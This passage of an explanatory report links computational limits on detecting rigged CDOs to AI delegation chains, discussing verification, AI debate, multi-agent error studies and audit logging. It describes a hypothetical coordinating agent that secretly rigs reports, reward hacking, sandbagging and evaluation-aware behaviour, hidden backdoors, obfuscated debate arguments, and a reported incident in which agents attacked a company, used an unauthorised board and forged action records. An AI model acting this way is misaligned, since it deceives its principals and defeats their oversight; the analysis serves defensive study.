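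The plan also has practical obstacles. A bank issues its CDOs over months or years, as loans come in and customers ask for particular mixtures, while a fixed network requires planning all the pools at once. Each mortgage can go into only one pool, so the network has to link pools to classes of mortgages rather than to individual loans, and the loans in a class are never quite identical. A seller who knew which loans in each class were worst could send them to the same few pools without changing the network. Zuckerman leaves open the cases of assets with different risks or sizes and of CDO-squareds, in which a second threshold would apply to the tranches that his theorem protects.

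### Public random draws

A simpler way to keep the seller from choosing the arrangement is to randomize it publicly. Arora and colleagues mention in a footnote that the designer could use random numbers from a trusted public authority. Buyers could then repeat the calculation to confirm that each loan was placed according to those numbers.

Zuckerman warns that if the random numbers used for pooling come from scrambling the current time with a cryptographic function, the seller can try many timestamps, or number his assets in different ways, and keep the most profitable result. He also warns that a fixed sequence, such as the digits of π, is not guaranteed to spread lemons evenly. His own network eliminates the chance of unfair pooling that any random draw carries.

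With the 1,000 pools and 1,000 lemon classes, random pooling leads to about 23 CDO failures on average. This expected number barely changes from one draw to the next, because extra lemons in one pool mean fewer in another. A seller who drew a million times and kept the worst draw for buyers would raise the expected number of failures by only about 0.1.

The seller gains more if he can choose the numbering after the draw. He could pick any ten pools and find the 1,000 classes that appear in the most of them. In a random network of this size, more than 1,000 classes appear in at least four of the ten. If he assigns his lemons to those classes, each of the ten pools holds about 400 lemons, and roughly eight of the pools fail.

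| Who decides the arrangement | Expected failures among 1,000 CDOs |
|---|---|
| Public draw, after the seller has numbered his assets | about 23 |
| Public draw, but the seller numbers his assets afterwards | at least 30 |
| The seller | up to about 212 |

The seller might do better than 30 with a cleverer search, but finding the densest patch in a random network is the same kind of problem that the buyer cannot feasibly solve. It is safest for the seller to publish a numbered list of his assets before the authority draws the numbers.

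At these sizes, a public draw protects buyers when there are 100 lemons per pool, where the theorem about fixed networks gives no guarantee. But a seller who must meet constraints, such as balancing regions or keeping certain loans out of certain pools, has to adjust the random arrangement, and each adjustment gives him some control over where the lemons go.

### Payoffs that are harder to shift

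Another approach changes how the CDO's payoff depends on defaults. Arora and colleagues explain that about √*D* lemons are enough to rig a pool because the payoff depends on the sum of the defaults. With a different payoff rule, the seller might need many more lemons, and the denser patch would be easier to find.

A 2009 paper considered two functions of this kind. One is a tree of majorities, which divides the assets into groups of three and counts a group as failed if at least two of its members default. It then combines the groups in threes by the same rule until one result remains. If each asset defaults independently 10% of the time, a group of three assets fails 2.8% of the time, a group of three such groups 0.23%, and a group at the next level 0.0016%.

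With eight levels, the tree has 6,561 assets, and an honest tree almost never fails. The seller needs 256 lemons in exactly the right positions to give the tree a 50% chance of failing, compared with about 81 for an ordinary binary CDO of the same size whose threshold is three standard deviations above the average. Using 256 lemons instead of 81 would produce about 100 times as many extra four-cycles. If a public draw also assigned the positions within the tree, the seller would need about 2,900 lemons, or 44% of the pool.

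The drawback is that the payout of such a contract no longer matches the money in the pool. The tree fails if 256 badly placed assets default, even though 96% of the pool has paid. It also succeeds if only 256 well-placed assets survive, when the pool has almost nothing left to pay with. A bank could offer the contract as a bet, but could not fund it from the loans. At the 50% default rate of the original model, the tree would fail half the time even without lemons, so the contract would not be safe either.

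The other function pays if the number of surviving assets is odd. Lemons have almost no influence on it, because a single good asset with a 50% chance of default makes odd and even equally likely. But the investor can lose the whole payoff if one more loan is repaid, and whoever controls the last loan to be settled controls the payoff. Arora and colleagues present these alternatives as a positive result within their simplified model, and leave open how to adapt them to realistic correlations and to the timing of defaults.

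### Rules on data, layers and conflicts

Regulators cannot search for rigged pools any faster than buyers can. The 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* says that regulators would find this kind of cherry-picking difficult to control even if every trade were on a public exchange. The rules governments adopted after the crisis mostly deal with missing data and the seller's motives.

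The main US rule on data is the SEC's Regulation AB II. Since November 2016 it has required anyone who sells publicly registered mortgage securities to file standardized information on each loan, with up to 270 items per mortgage. It also covers car loans, commercial mortgages and resecuritizations of such assets. This removes part of the first obstacle, and it may matter more than a complete list of pools would. A buyer who can recognize a bad loan does not have to look for a patch, because the seller no longer has private information about which loans are bad.

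The rule does not cover private sales, though, and banks sold their CDOs privately. They have since sold nearly all of their mortgage bonds privately too. In September 2025 the SEC asked for comments on changing the loan-level requirements for mortgages to bring sellers back to the public market. The rule also does not speed up the search for a patch if a buyer still cannot tell which loans are bad.

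The European Union's Securitisation Regulation of 2017, which has applied since 2019, restricts layering itself by barring new deals from including tranches of earlier deals in their pools. Supervisors can allow exceptions, for instance to wind up a failing bank or to protect investors when the underlying loans have gone bad. This ban on resecuritization would cover the typical CDO of 2006, which pooled tranches of mortgage bonds, as well as CDO-squareds.

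The ban mainly addresses missing data. A buyer of a single mortgage bond has one prospectus to read, compared with millions of pages for a CDO-squared by Haldane's figures. The ban also removes the outer threshold that turned a $60,000 shortfall into a $25 million loss in the earlier example. A seller with many single-layer pools could still concentrate lemons in some of them, and the ban would not make this easier for a buyer to detect.

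The EU is revising this framework. The European Commission presented its proposals on 17 June 2025, according to European DataWarehouse's *EU Securitisation Reform*. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors endorse Council's negotiating mandate for reform of the regulatory framework* (2025) reported that the member states approved their negotiating position that December. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the Parliament's position on 6 May 2026, according to Orrick's *European Parliament Finalises Securitisation Regulation and Capital Requirements Regulation Reform Proposals* (2026).

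Much of the negotiation concerns how much checking investors must do. According to Agence Europe's *EU co-legislators hold first interinstitutional negotiations on revision of EU securitisation framework* (2026), the negotiators saw possible agreement at the first joint session on 17 June on a limited easing of due diligence, the checks investors must make before they buy. At the second session, on 7 July, they agreed to lower the guarantee a deal needs to qualify for planned waivers. Walkers' *EU Securitisation Review* (2026) gives the new threshold as 10% for deals that meet the EU's "simple, transparent and standardised" label and 15% for others, subject to a wider agreement on the waivers. The Irish government, which chairs the member states' side, wants to finish by the end of 2026.

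According to Mondaq's *EU Securitisation Framework*, the changes are unlikely to take effect before mid-2027, and the existing regulation, including the ban, remains law until they do. Lighter due diligence could matter to buyers like those who lost money in 2007, when many investors relied on ratings and skipped checks they could have made, but not to the buyer in the Princeton model, for whom no feasible amount of checking is enough.

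Capital rules discourage layering without forbidding it, by making banks hold far more capital against resecuritizations than against other securitizations. The Basel Committee sets international standards that national regulators write into law. Its standard since 2018 sets a minimum risk weight of 15% for most senior tranches and 100% for any tranche of a resecuritization. At the basic capital ratio of 8%, a bank that holds $100 million of a senior tranche needs at least $1.2 million of capital at the 15% weight and $8 million at the 100% weight.

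This changes motives by removing, for layered deals, the capital advantage that Miller examined in his study of the Recourse Rule. It gives the buyer no new information and applies equally to honest and rigged pools, so it reduces rigging only by reducing resecuritization. The EU reform also covers bank capital. Matheson's *The EU Securitisation Framework* reports that the European Central Bank supported the proposals in November 2025 but suggested changes.

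The SEC's Rule 192 bars a deal's underwriters, sponsors and placement agents from betting against the deal until a year after the sale closes, for example by shorting its securities or buying credit default swaps on them. It exempts hedging, market-making and commitments to provide liquidity. The rule is aimed at the conduct that led to lawsuits after the financial crisis. The SEC adopted it in 2023 to implement a provision of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, and it applies to deals that close on or after 9 June 2025.

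A bank that did what Goldman did with Hudson 1 would now have to fit its bet into one of those exceptions. An outside investor who only suggests assets, as Paulson did for Abacus, may fall outside the rule unless he has a contractual right to shape the pool. The seller in the Princeton model never makes a prohibited bet, because he profits by keeping what remains after the CDOs have paid. Rules that make sellers keep part of the risk, usually 5%, do not deter him either, because he already keeps the junior claim on every pool.

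The EU regulation's rule on selection comes closer to covering this seller. A lender may not choose assets for a deal with the aim of making them perform worse than comparable assets that it keeps. That covers a bank that sells its bad loans and keeps the good ones. But the seller in the model sells claims on everything he owns, so there are no retained assets to compare. His advantage comes from dividing the loans unevenly among the buyers, and a rule against that would have to compare one pool with another. A regulator could avoid the comparison by requiring a public draw, which removes the seller's choice.

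## When the principal of a chain of AI agents would face the same barrier

O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?*, an article for software professionals, describes an AI assistant that books a meeting, summarizes a financial report and emails the highlights to three people. The assistant calls on a calendar agent, a document agent and an email agent, each of which decides for itself what to include. The principal, the person who gave the instruction, may see only the finished email.

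A delegation chain can have many steps. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes an agent A that gives a task to B, which passes part of it to C. A has no agreement with C and often cannot watch C work, so B checks C's result and sends A a signed summary of it along with B's own work. The paper's sample summary includes the entry "quality score: 0.87". A then has to decide whether B is good at checking C, and the paper suggests that a trusted third party certify B's methods. The rating agencies worked in a similar way when they based a CDO's rating on the ratings of the bonds in its pool.

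### Mapping the CDO model onto a chain

Many chains have one coordinating agent, which splits the task among worker agents and merges what they return. This agent is in roughly the position of the seller in the CDO model:

| CDO model | Delegation chain |
|---|---|
| Asset | A single finding that a worker agent returns |
| Asset class | A source that supplies many findings, such as a study or a database |
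| Pool | The findings merged into one report |
| Payoff threshold | The number of favourable findings that a report needs for a "yes" |
| Lemon class | A source that the coordinating agent knows to be bad |
| Seller | The coordinating agent |
| Buyer | The principal |

This mapping is an inference, since none of the works on delegation discussed here compares agents with securitization. A newsletter from AI² Advisory compares AI agents with subprime mortgages, but it is about pricing the risk that agents create. It argues that this is harder than pricing mortgage risk because models keep changing, their reasoning is often unavailable, and a fault in one agent can spread to others. It does not discuss which inputs an agent chooses or how reports build on other reports.

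### Testing the conditions

In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, the seller knows which assets are bad. A coordinating agent often has a similar advantage, because it sees all the workers' output, including failed attempts and disagreements left out of the final report. But it may not know which findings are bad, in which case it cannot place them strategically. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

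The seller also decides which asset goes into which pool. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish narrow tasks with strict specifications from open-ended ones, in which an agent may break up the goal as it sees fit. Only an agent with an open-ended task has the seller's freedom, and a principal can remove it by deciding the division of work or drawing it at random.

Buyers have to search for a pattern that exists only if many pools draw on the same asset classes. The assistant in the O'Reilly example produces one email, so there is no network to search. Its email agent can still leave out an awkward figure, but the principal can find the omission by reading the financial report. Chains that produce thousands of reports from the same set of sources come closer to the CDO model.

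Rigging does the most harm when a small change in the inputs flips the result. Suppose that 80 of a report's 400 findings are biased and always favourable, while the rest are favourable half of the time. The share of favourable findings then rises from 50% to 60% on average. A principal who wants an estimate of that share is off by ten percentage points, but one who wants a yes or no may get the wrong answer.

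Finally, the barrier exists only if the buyer has no easy way to check a single asset. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a machine can check, with open-ended research, which needs either a trusted agent or expensive human review.

Even when all of these conditions hold, limited computing power is the obstacle only if the principal has a record of which sources went into each report and a good estimate of how many sources are bad. Without the record, missing data stops the principal first, as it did real CDO buyers.

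### A case that meets every condition

Suppose a drug company asks a coordinating agent which of 1,000 compounds deserve a laboratory test. Worker agents extract findings from 10,000 published studies. For each compound, the coordinating agent merges one finding from each of 400 studies into a report, so each study contributes to 40 reports. It recommends testing a compound if more than 230 of the 400 findings are favourable.

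Suppose for simplicity that all 1,000 compounds are worthless and that a finding from a sound study favours a compound half the time. A report then has 200 favourable findings on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and about one compound in 1,000 gets a recommendation by luck. But 500 of the studies are unreliable and favour every compound. The coordinating agent can recognize these studies, whereas the company could do so only by repeating their experiments. The agent belongs to a firm that earns a fee for every compound tested.

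The unreliable studies supply 20,000 findings. The harm they do depends on where the agent puts them:

| Where the 20,000 biased findings go | Worthless compounds recommended | What the company could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered by chance | about 20 | No pattern |
| 80 in each of 15 reports, the rest scattered | about 30 | No more than chance would produce |
| 80 in each of 250 reports | about 215 | A clear pattern |

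The company could detect the arrangement in the last row with a laptop, by counting the studies that each pair of reports shares. If the agent assigns studies at random, two reports share about 16 studies, and a few hundred of the 499,500 pairs share 30 or more. In the rigged arrangement, two rigged reports share about 23, and more than 2,000 pairs share 30 or more.

No amount of computing would let the company prove the rigging in the middle row. In an honest portfolio, the 500 studies that appear most often in any 15 reports supply, by chance alone, an average of about 80 findings per report, which is as dense as the patch the agent planted. The company's problem here is that it does not know which studies are unreliable.

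At these sizes, the case meets every condition, but limited computing power adds almost nothing to the loss, as in the CDO examples of similar size. The densest subgraph assumption concerns much larger networks. Such networks are less far-fetched with AI agents than in finance, because an agent could write a million reports more easily than a bank could issue a million CDOs.

A second layer can make even the small patch matter. Suppose the company will fund a new research programme if the reports recommend at least 25 compounds. This happens about 15% of the time when the biased findings are scattered by chance, and about 90% of the time when 15 reports are rigged. As with a CDO-squared, the outer threshold enlarges a small difference in the layer below.

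### Deliberate bias and ordinary error

The first row of the table also describes an agent that makes honest mistakes. If it cannot tell reliable studies from unreliable ones, it scatters the unreliable ones at random, and the company gets about 20 bad recommendations. The same number of unreliable studies does ten times as much harm when an agent knows which they are and arranges them without restraint.

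Errors shared by all the workers are a separate problem. If every worker runs on the same model and misreads studies in the same way, all the reports are biased in the same direction. This resembles a recession in the CDO model, and no pattern of shared sources would reveal it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few underlying models can make failures happen together.

A principal who sees only results may be unable to tell these causes apart. Tomašev and colleagues write that delegation between agents is opaque, which makes incompetence hard to distinguish from malice. They say most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or behaved differently when they detected an evaluation.

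An agent could also rig reports without planning to. If its developers reward it for each compound that goes to the laboratory, training may favour arranging findings in whatever way produces more recommendations. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure its designers chose while defeating their purpose. The company would lose as much as it would to a dishonest agent, but a search for intent would find nothing.

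### A case that fails one condition

Now suppose that the company asks for software made up of 500 functions and has written a precise specification and 20 automated tests for each one. Four of the five conditions may hold: the coordinating agent may know that 25 of the functions are faulty, it may decide which programs use them, many programs may share a function, and a single fault may bring down a whole program. But the company can run all 10,000 tests in about 17 minutes if each takes a tenth of a second, and reject any function that fails, so the agent gains nothing by choosing where to put the faulty ones.

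The work also grows only in proportion to the number of functions. Tomašev and colleagues base a design rule on this, which they call contract-first decomposition. A delegator should hand over a task only if it can check the outcome precisely, and should otherwise keep splitting the task until each part fits an available check, such as automated tests or a formal proof. The rule does not help with the 10,000 studies, because the company could not check the findings even if the report were split into single ones.

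Even for code, the tests have to cover what matters. If a function takes a 64-bit number and misbehaves on exactly one value, a billion random tests have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding it. Tomašev and colleagues list this kind of hidden flaw among the threats to delegation, because a worker can complete its task and also plant a concealed trigger that it or someone else can use later. Theorists have shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide a flaw in it that no efficient test of its answers will reveal.

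### What a proof of each step would establish

A principal could demand a proof that each agent followed its instructions, rather than test the results. In an interactive proof, a prover with a lot of computing power convinces a checker with very little by answering random questions. A prover defending a false claim would almost certainly get at least one wrong. Later systems replace this exchange with a short file that anyone can check.

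*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that an agent attach a cryptographic certificate to some or all of its actions. The principal and the agent first agree on a condition that a correct action must meet. The agent then supplies the action with a certificate that the condition holds, and the principal checks the certificate without repeating the work or seeing all of the private data behind it. This resembles George Necula's proof-carrying code of 1997, in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the user's safety rules. The newer proposal does not restrict how the agent is built.

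Proof-carrying data lets each proof in a chain include a check of the one before it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a version for agents, in which the prover at each step takes the previous step's output and proof, checks that proof as part of its own computation, and produces a new proof covering both its work and the check. A principal who verifies the last proof has therefore verified the whole chain, however long it is.

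In the drug example, each of the 1,000 reports could come with a valid proof that the agent counted 400 findings correctly and applied the threshold of 230. The rigged reports would have valid proofs too, because the agent counts correctly in all of them and the agreed condition doesn't restrict which studies it chooses.

The company could extend the condition to require a proof that the agent assigned the studies by a public random draw, like the one proposed for CDOs. That would prevent the agent from rigging the result by choosing where to place studies. But the company cannot write "this study is reliable" as a condition for a computer to check, so about 20 worthless compounds would still get through.

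Some weaker schemes deal with false statements between agents. When one agent tells another that "the tests passed", the receiver ordinarily has only the sender's word. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) proposes that each claim carry signed records from a log the sending agent cannot write to. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report never counts as proven. In Ghosh's own trial, receivers accepted 10 of 712 false messages, and all 10 were backed by outdated records. In the drug example, this scheme would stop the coordinating agent from inventing findings but not from rigging the reports, since a rigged report consists of findings the workers actually extracted from real studies.

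Other schemes regulate what an agent is permitted to do. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes types of delegation with built-in limits, such as a maximum chain length, an expiry date or a requirement that several principals approve. An agent can respect all of these limits and still choose the worst studies.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Another way to check a complicated result is to have a second AI attack it. In AI debate, two systems argue about an answer before a human judge who could not work it out alone. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other picks the claim it thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to decide. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The judge does not need to understand the whole change, because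 the debaters may narrow their dispute to which version of a library the company uses.

This breaks down when a dishonest debater divides an easy question into hard pieces. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. The 1,000-digit number in the unemployment contract is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, although nobody can feasibly factor it. A debater who claims that it is prime can divide all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can say which. If the opponent guesses a range, the first debater divides it into ten again. If only one claim is false in each round, an opponent who guesses for six rounds succeeds about one time in a million.

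A coordinating agent could defend a wrong conclusion to a checking agent in the same way. This requires less than rigging a portfolio, because the agent does not have to know where the flaw is and needs only one report, not several that share sources. The principal's difficulty also differs from the CDO buyer's. Under the densest subgraph assumption, the buyer cannot feasibly tell that anything is wrong, whereas the checker in the prime-number example is sure that something is wrong but cannot find the error. A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody finds a mistake could therefore accept a wrong conclusion.

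Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol in which no one has to point to the mistake. A prover divides its argument into claims, and an estimator states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then has to pick a claim for which the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error. If one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only about 10 percentage points, or about one point after another round of the same kind, and the dishonest prover earns almost nothing.

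They prove that an honest estimator can always avoid losing on average with effort comparable to the prover's, even when the prover obfuscates. But the effort required grows in proportion to 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims per round. Five claims give a factor of about 33,000 and ten give about a billion, so a prover would have to divide a report with 400 findings into small groups, in several layers.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable. Suppose the answer to each claim is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that a majority do. Overturning that conclusion requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

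The same calculation applies to the compound reports if all 400 findings are treated as claims at once. If 200 findings are favourable, 31 of the other 200 would have to change for the report to recommend a test, and ρ is about 6.5. If exactly 230 are favourable, changing any one of the other 170 is enough, and ρ is 170. Verdicts close to a threshold are therefore the hardest to defend in a debate. The number of debates needed to train the systems grows roughly as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 270 debates for the first report and about 5 million for the second.

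The protocol rejects a true argument that has only unstable forms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from a false one. Honest sellers of CDOs are hurt in a similar way when buyers cannot check their pools. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims by computer and save this kind of debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. An earlier preprint contained an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error but leaves open whether stability is necessary.

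The guarantee also assumes that a human can judge the final claim in the debate. For the software change, that claim might be about which library version is installed, which a person can quickly look up. For the drug company, it might be that a certain study is reliable, which the company can settle only by repeating the experiment. It could afford to do this for a few studies, but not for all 10,000.

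## How well layered AI work can be checked in practice

A principal who cannot check every source can ask other agents to look for mistakes, have people review the results, or examine a sample. Researchers tested the first two approaches in 2025 and 2026, almost always on agents that made unintentional mistakes. None tested a coordinating agent that knows which sources are bad and decides where to put them, so their results cover ordinary errors in layered work but not rigging.

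### Errors in teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team. It covered 260 combinations of model, team and task, using six sets of test tasks and models up to the level of GPT-5. Every team had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget as the single agent.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average success | Extra turns compared with one agent | Error factor from the logs |
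|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Separate agents | A program joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Debate | Agents discuss the task in rounds | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator | One agent divides the work and checks what comes back | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator with discussion | Workers also talk to one another | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

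Kim and colleagues estimate the factor of 17.2 in the last column from the agents' logs. It measures the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers, and it is hard to interpret for separate agents, which never coordinate. Separate agents failed on 63% of the tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53%. The other teams failed about as often as the single agent.

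The averages combine very different results from different tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 81% more often than a single agent, because the workers could study regulation, company filings and operations in parallel. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Steps depend on each other in the same way in a delegation chain where each agent builds on the previous agent's output.

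Larger teams also use more of their budget on communication between agents. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and a curve fitted to the results predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, this leaves each agent little room to reason. Kim and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four agents, although one of the weaker models kept improving up to seven agents.

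Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, so more than three quarters of the errors remained. Coordinators were best at catching omissions. Agents overlooked facts established earlier at a rate of 8.3% with a coordinator and 24.1% when they worked separately. But in the drug example, the coordinating agent itself might rig the reports, and its checks on the workers wouldn't prevent that.

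An outside checker also misses a lot. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular systems built on older models, which failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds, such as unclear roles, agents working at cross purposes and missing checks on the output. Labelling 150 logs took each expert more than 20 hours. At that rate, one person would have needed over 200 hours to label all 1,642 logs, so they had an AI model do most of the labelling.

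Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, notes that the model's labels matched the experts' 94% of the time. But the model missed 23% of the failures the experts marked, and 38% when it had no worked examples. Most kinds of failure are absent from most logs, so a checker can agree with experts nearly all the time and still miss many failures. Meiklejohn also cites a 15.6% gain from adding a check on whether the output met the overall goal.

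### What happens to a document after twenty edits

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how documents degrade when people repeatedly delegate edits to AI models. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, with editing tasks that a later edit could undo. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files in date order. A model that makes no mistakes returns the original ledger, so they could check for mistakes just by comparing the two versions.

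Each edit started a new session that saw only the current documents, much as an agent in a chain sees only what the previous one passed on. The same model did every edit, however, and nobody checked the document in between. The table gives the share of the original that survived, for the three best models:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe failure |
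|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |

GPT 5.4 kept 71.5% of the document after 20 edits. If every pair of edits had done as much damage as the first pair, it would have kept about 56%. After 100 edits, less than 60% was left. Length also mattered. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but only 60% of documents ten times as long.

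About 80% of the total loss came from a few severe failures, in which a document lost at least 10 points in a single pair of edits. A principal who inspects only one pair in ten will therefore usually find nothing wrong, but comparing the final document with the original will reveal the damage.

That comparison was possible because Laban and colleagues chose reversible tasks and wrote a separate comparison program for each field. When they used GPT 5.4 as a judge instead, its scores explained at most a quarter of the variation in the damage. Many delegated tasks also can't be reversed, such as condensing 400 studies into a one-page report.

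Python code was the exception, since 17 of the 19 models edited it without loss. Laban and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can verify the answer. Those are also the fields where a principal can check the work most easily. The models are also improving quickly. GPT 4o, released 16 months before GPT 5.4, kept only 15% after 20 edits.

### How much people can review

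He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The company reached the goal after ten months.

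By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 89% also applies to early 2025, the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, about 39% at first and 21% at the end, and approved about half without comment throughout. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, which suggests that reviewers were already doing nearly as much careful review as they could.

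Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses undiscovered defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. Software is also a favourable case for checking, because automated tests catch some of what reviewers overlook.

Open-source projects have changed less evenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 public code repositories from 224 organizations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and typically 8 points fewer of those with it. That gap disappears when the analysis gives each contributor a separate weight. The human review rate fell below 30% for contributors labeled "fleet operators", which suggests people running many agents. That group's rate was already about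 50% in early 2024, before AI tools left any trace in the data, so AI does not account for the whole difference.

Research takes far longer to review than code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. The agents did all the programming, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up their results. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the write-ups, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 out of 6. A further run with a different model had similar weaknesses.

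The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the experts' objections, such as the use of hand-picked data, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats. One reviewing tool was more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments, but they could not tell whether the AI reviewers can recognize good research, because both papers were bad.

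Grading took the experts days, which is why the study covers only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves, so they may have been harsher than outside reviewers would be. Ordinary peer review takes less time but is inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

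This kind of noise makes cherry-picking easier. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. If reviewers accept one bad paper in ten, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Someone who sees only the accepted paper can't learn about the other submissions by analyzing it, and would need a record of them.

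### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Investigators faced a larger version of this problem after agents run by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. Reading them all at one minute each would take one person 146 eight-hour days. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of their report as reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

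The investigators succeeded only with OpenAI's help. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let the investigators run far more model queries than usual so they could analyse the material quickly.

The records had gaps that more reading could not fill. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it, and they could test their method against only 20 known times. In 96 transcripts, agents had inserted false records of actions. METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

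According to The Decoder, METR has since called for AI companies to routinely log incidents of misbehaviour and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

### Records, identities and repeated steps

A log of a delegation chain could have one entry per step, with the agent's name, the model version, the instruction and a hash of each input and output. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If each entry also contains the previous entry's hash, anyone who alters an old entry has to rebuild all the later ones. An agent with access to the log could still rebuild the whole log, so someone outside the chain should keep a copy of the latest hash. For the same reason, the software that runs the agents should write the entries instead of the agents themselves,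 as in Ghosh's scheme for messages between agents.

For the drug company, the essential part of such a log is 400,000 lines, one for each finding in each of the 1,000 reports, and fits easily on a phone. With those lines the company can draw a map of the whole network of studies and reports, which no buyer of real CDOs had.

Agent identity ties each entry to someone who can be held responsible for it. Each agent signs its output with a secret key, and a certificate links the key to the person or firm that operates the agent. A principal can then keep a record of each operator's past work. This works only if operators can't freely create new identities, because otherwise an operator with a bad record can start again under another name. Signatures also don't prove that agents are independent, since a thousand agents with a thousand keys can all run on the same model.

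Repeating a step tests the work itself. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that relies on redundancy and consensus among agents rather than on improving each agent. If three agents each make a mistake 5% of the time, independently, a majority of them is wrong about 0.7% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.1%. But if every agent makes the same mistake on 2% of the items, a majority of five is still wrong about 2% of the time, and adding agents hardly helps.

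The agents should also answer before they see one another's answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that pressure to agree in a debate can silence a correct minority. It also cites a finding that a single agent with the same tools often does as well as a team at much lower cost. A principal can therefore sometimes avoid having to check a layer by not adding it, much as the EU did with resecuritizations.

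These tools help only if the principal uses the results. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system look trustworthy. Even a careful reader may struggle to explain a failure. *DCFA* (2026) calls this a research gap and proposes a way to trace failures to their causes.

### Sampling audits

A principal who can check single items, but not all of them, can check a random sample. If a share *p* of the items is flawed and the principal checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one flaw is

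1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Share of flawed items | Checking 100 | Checking 300 | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

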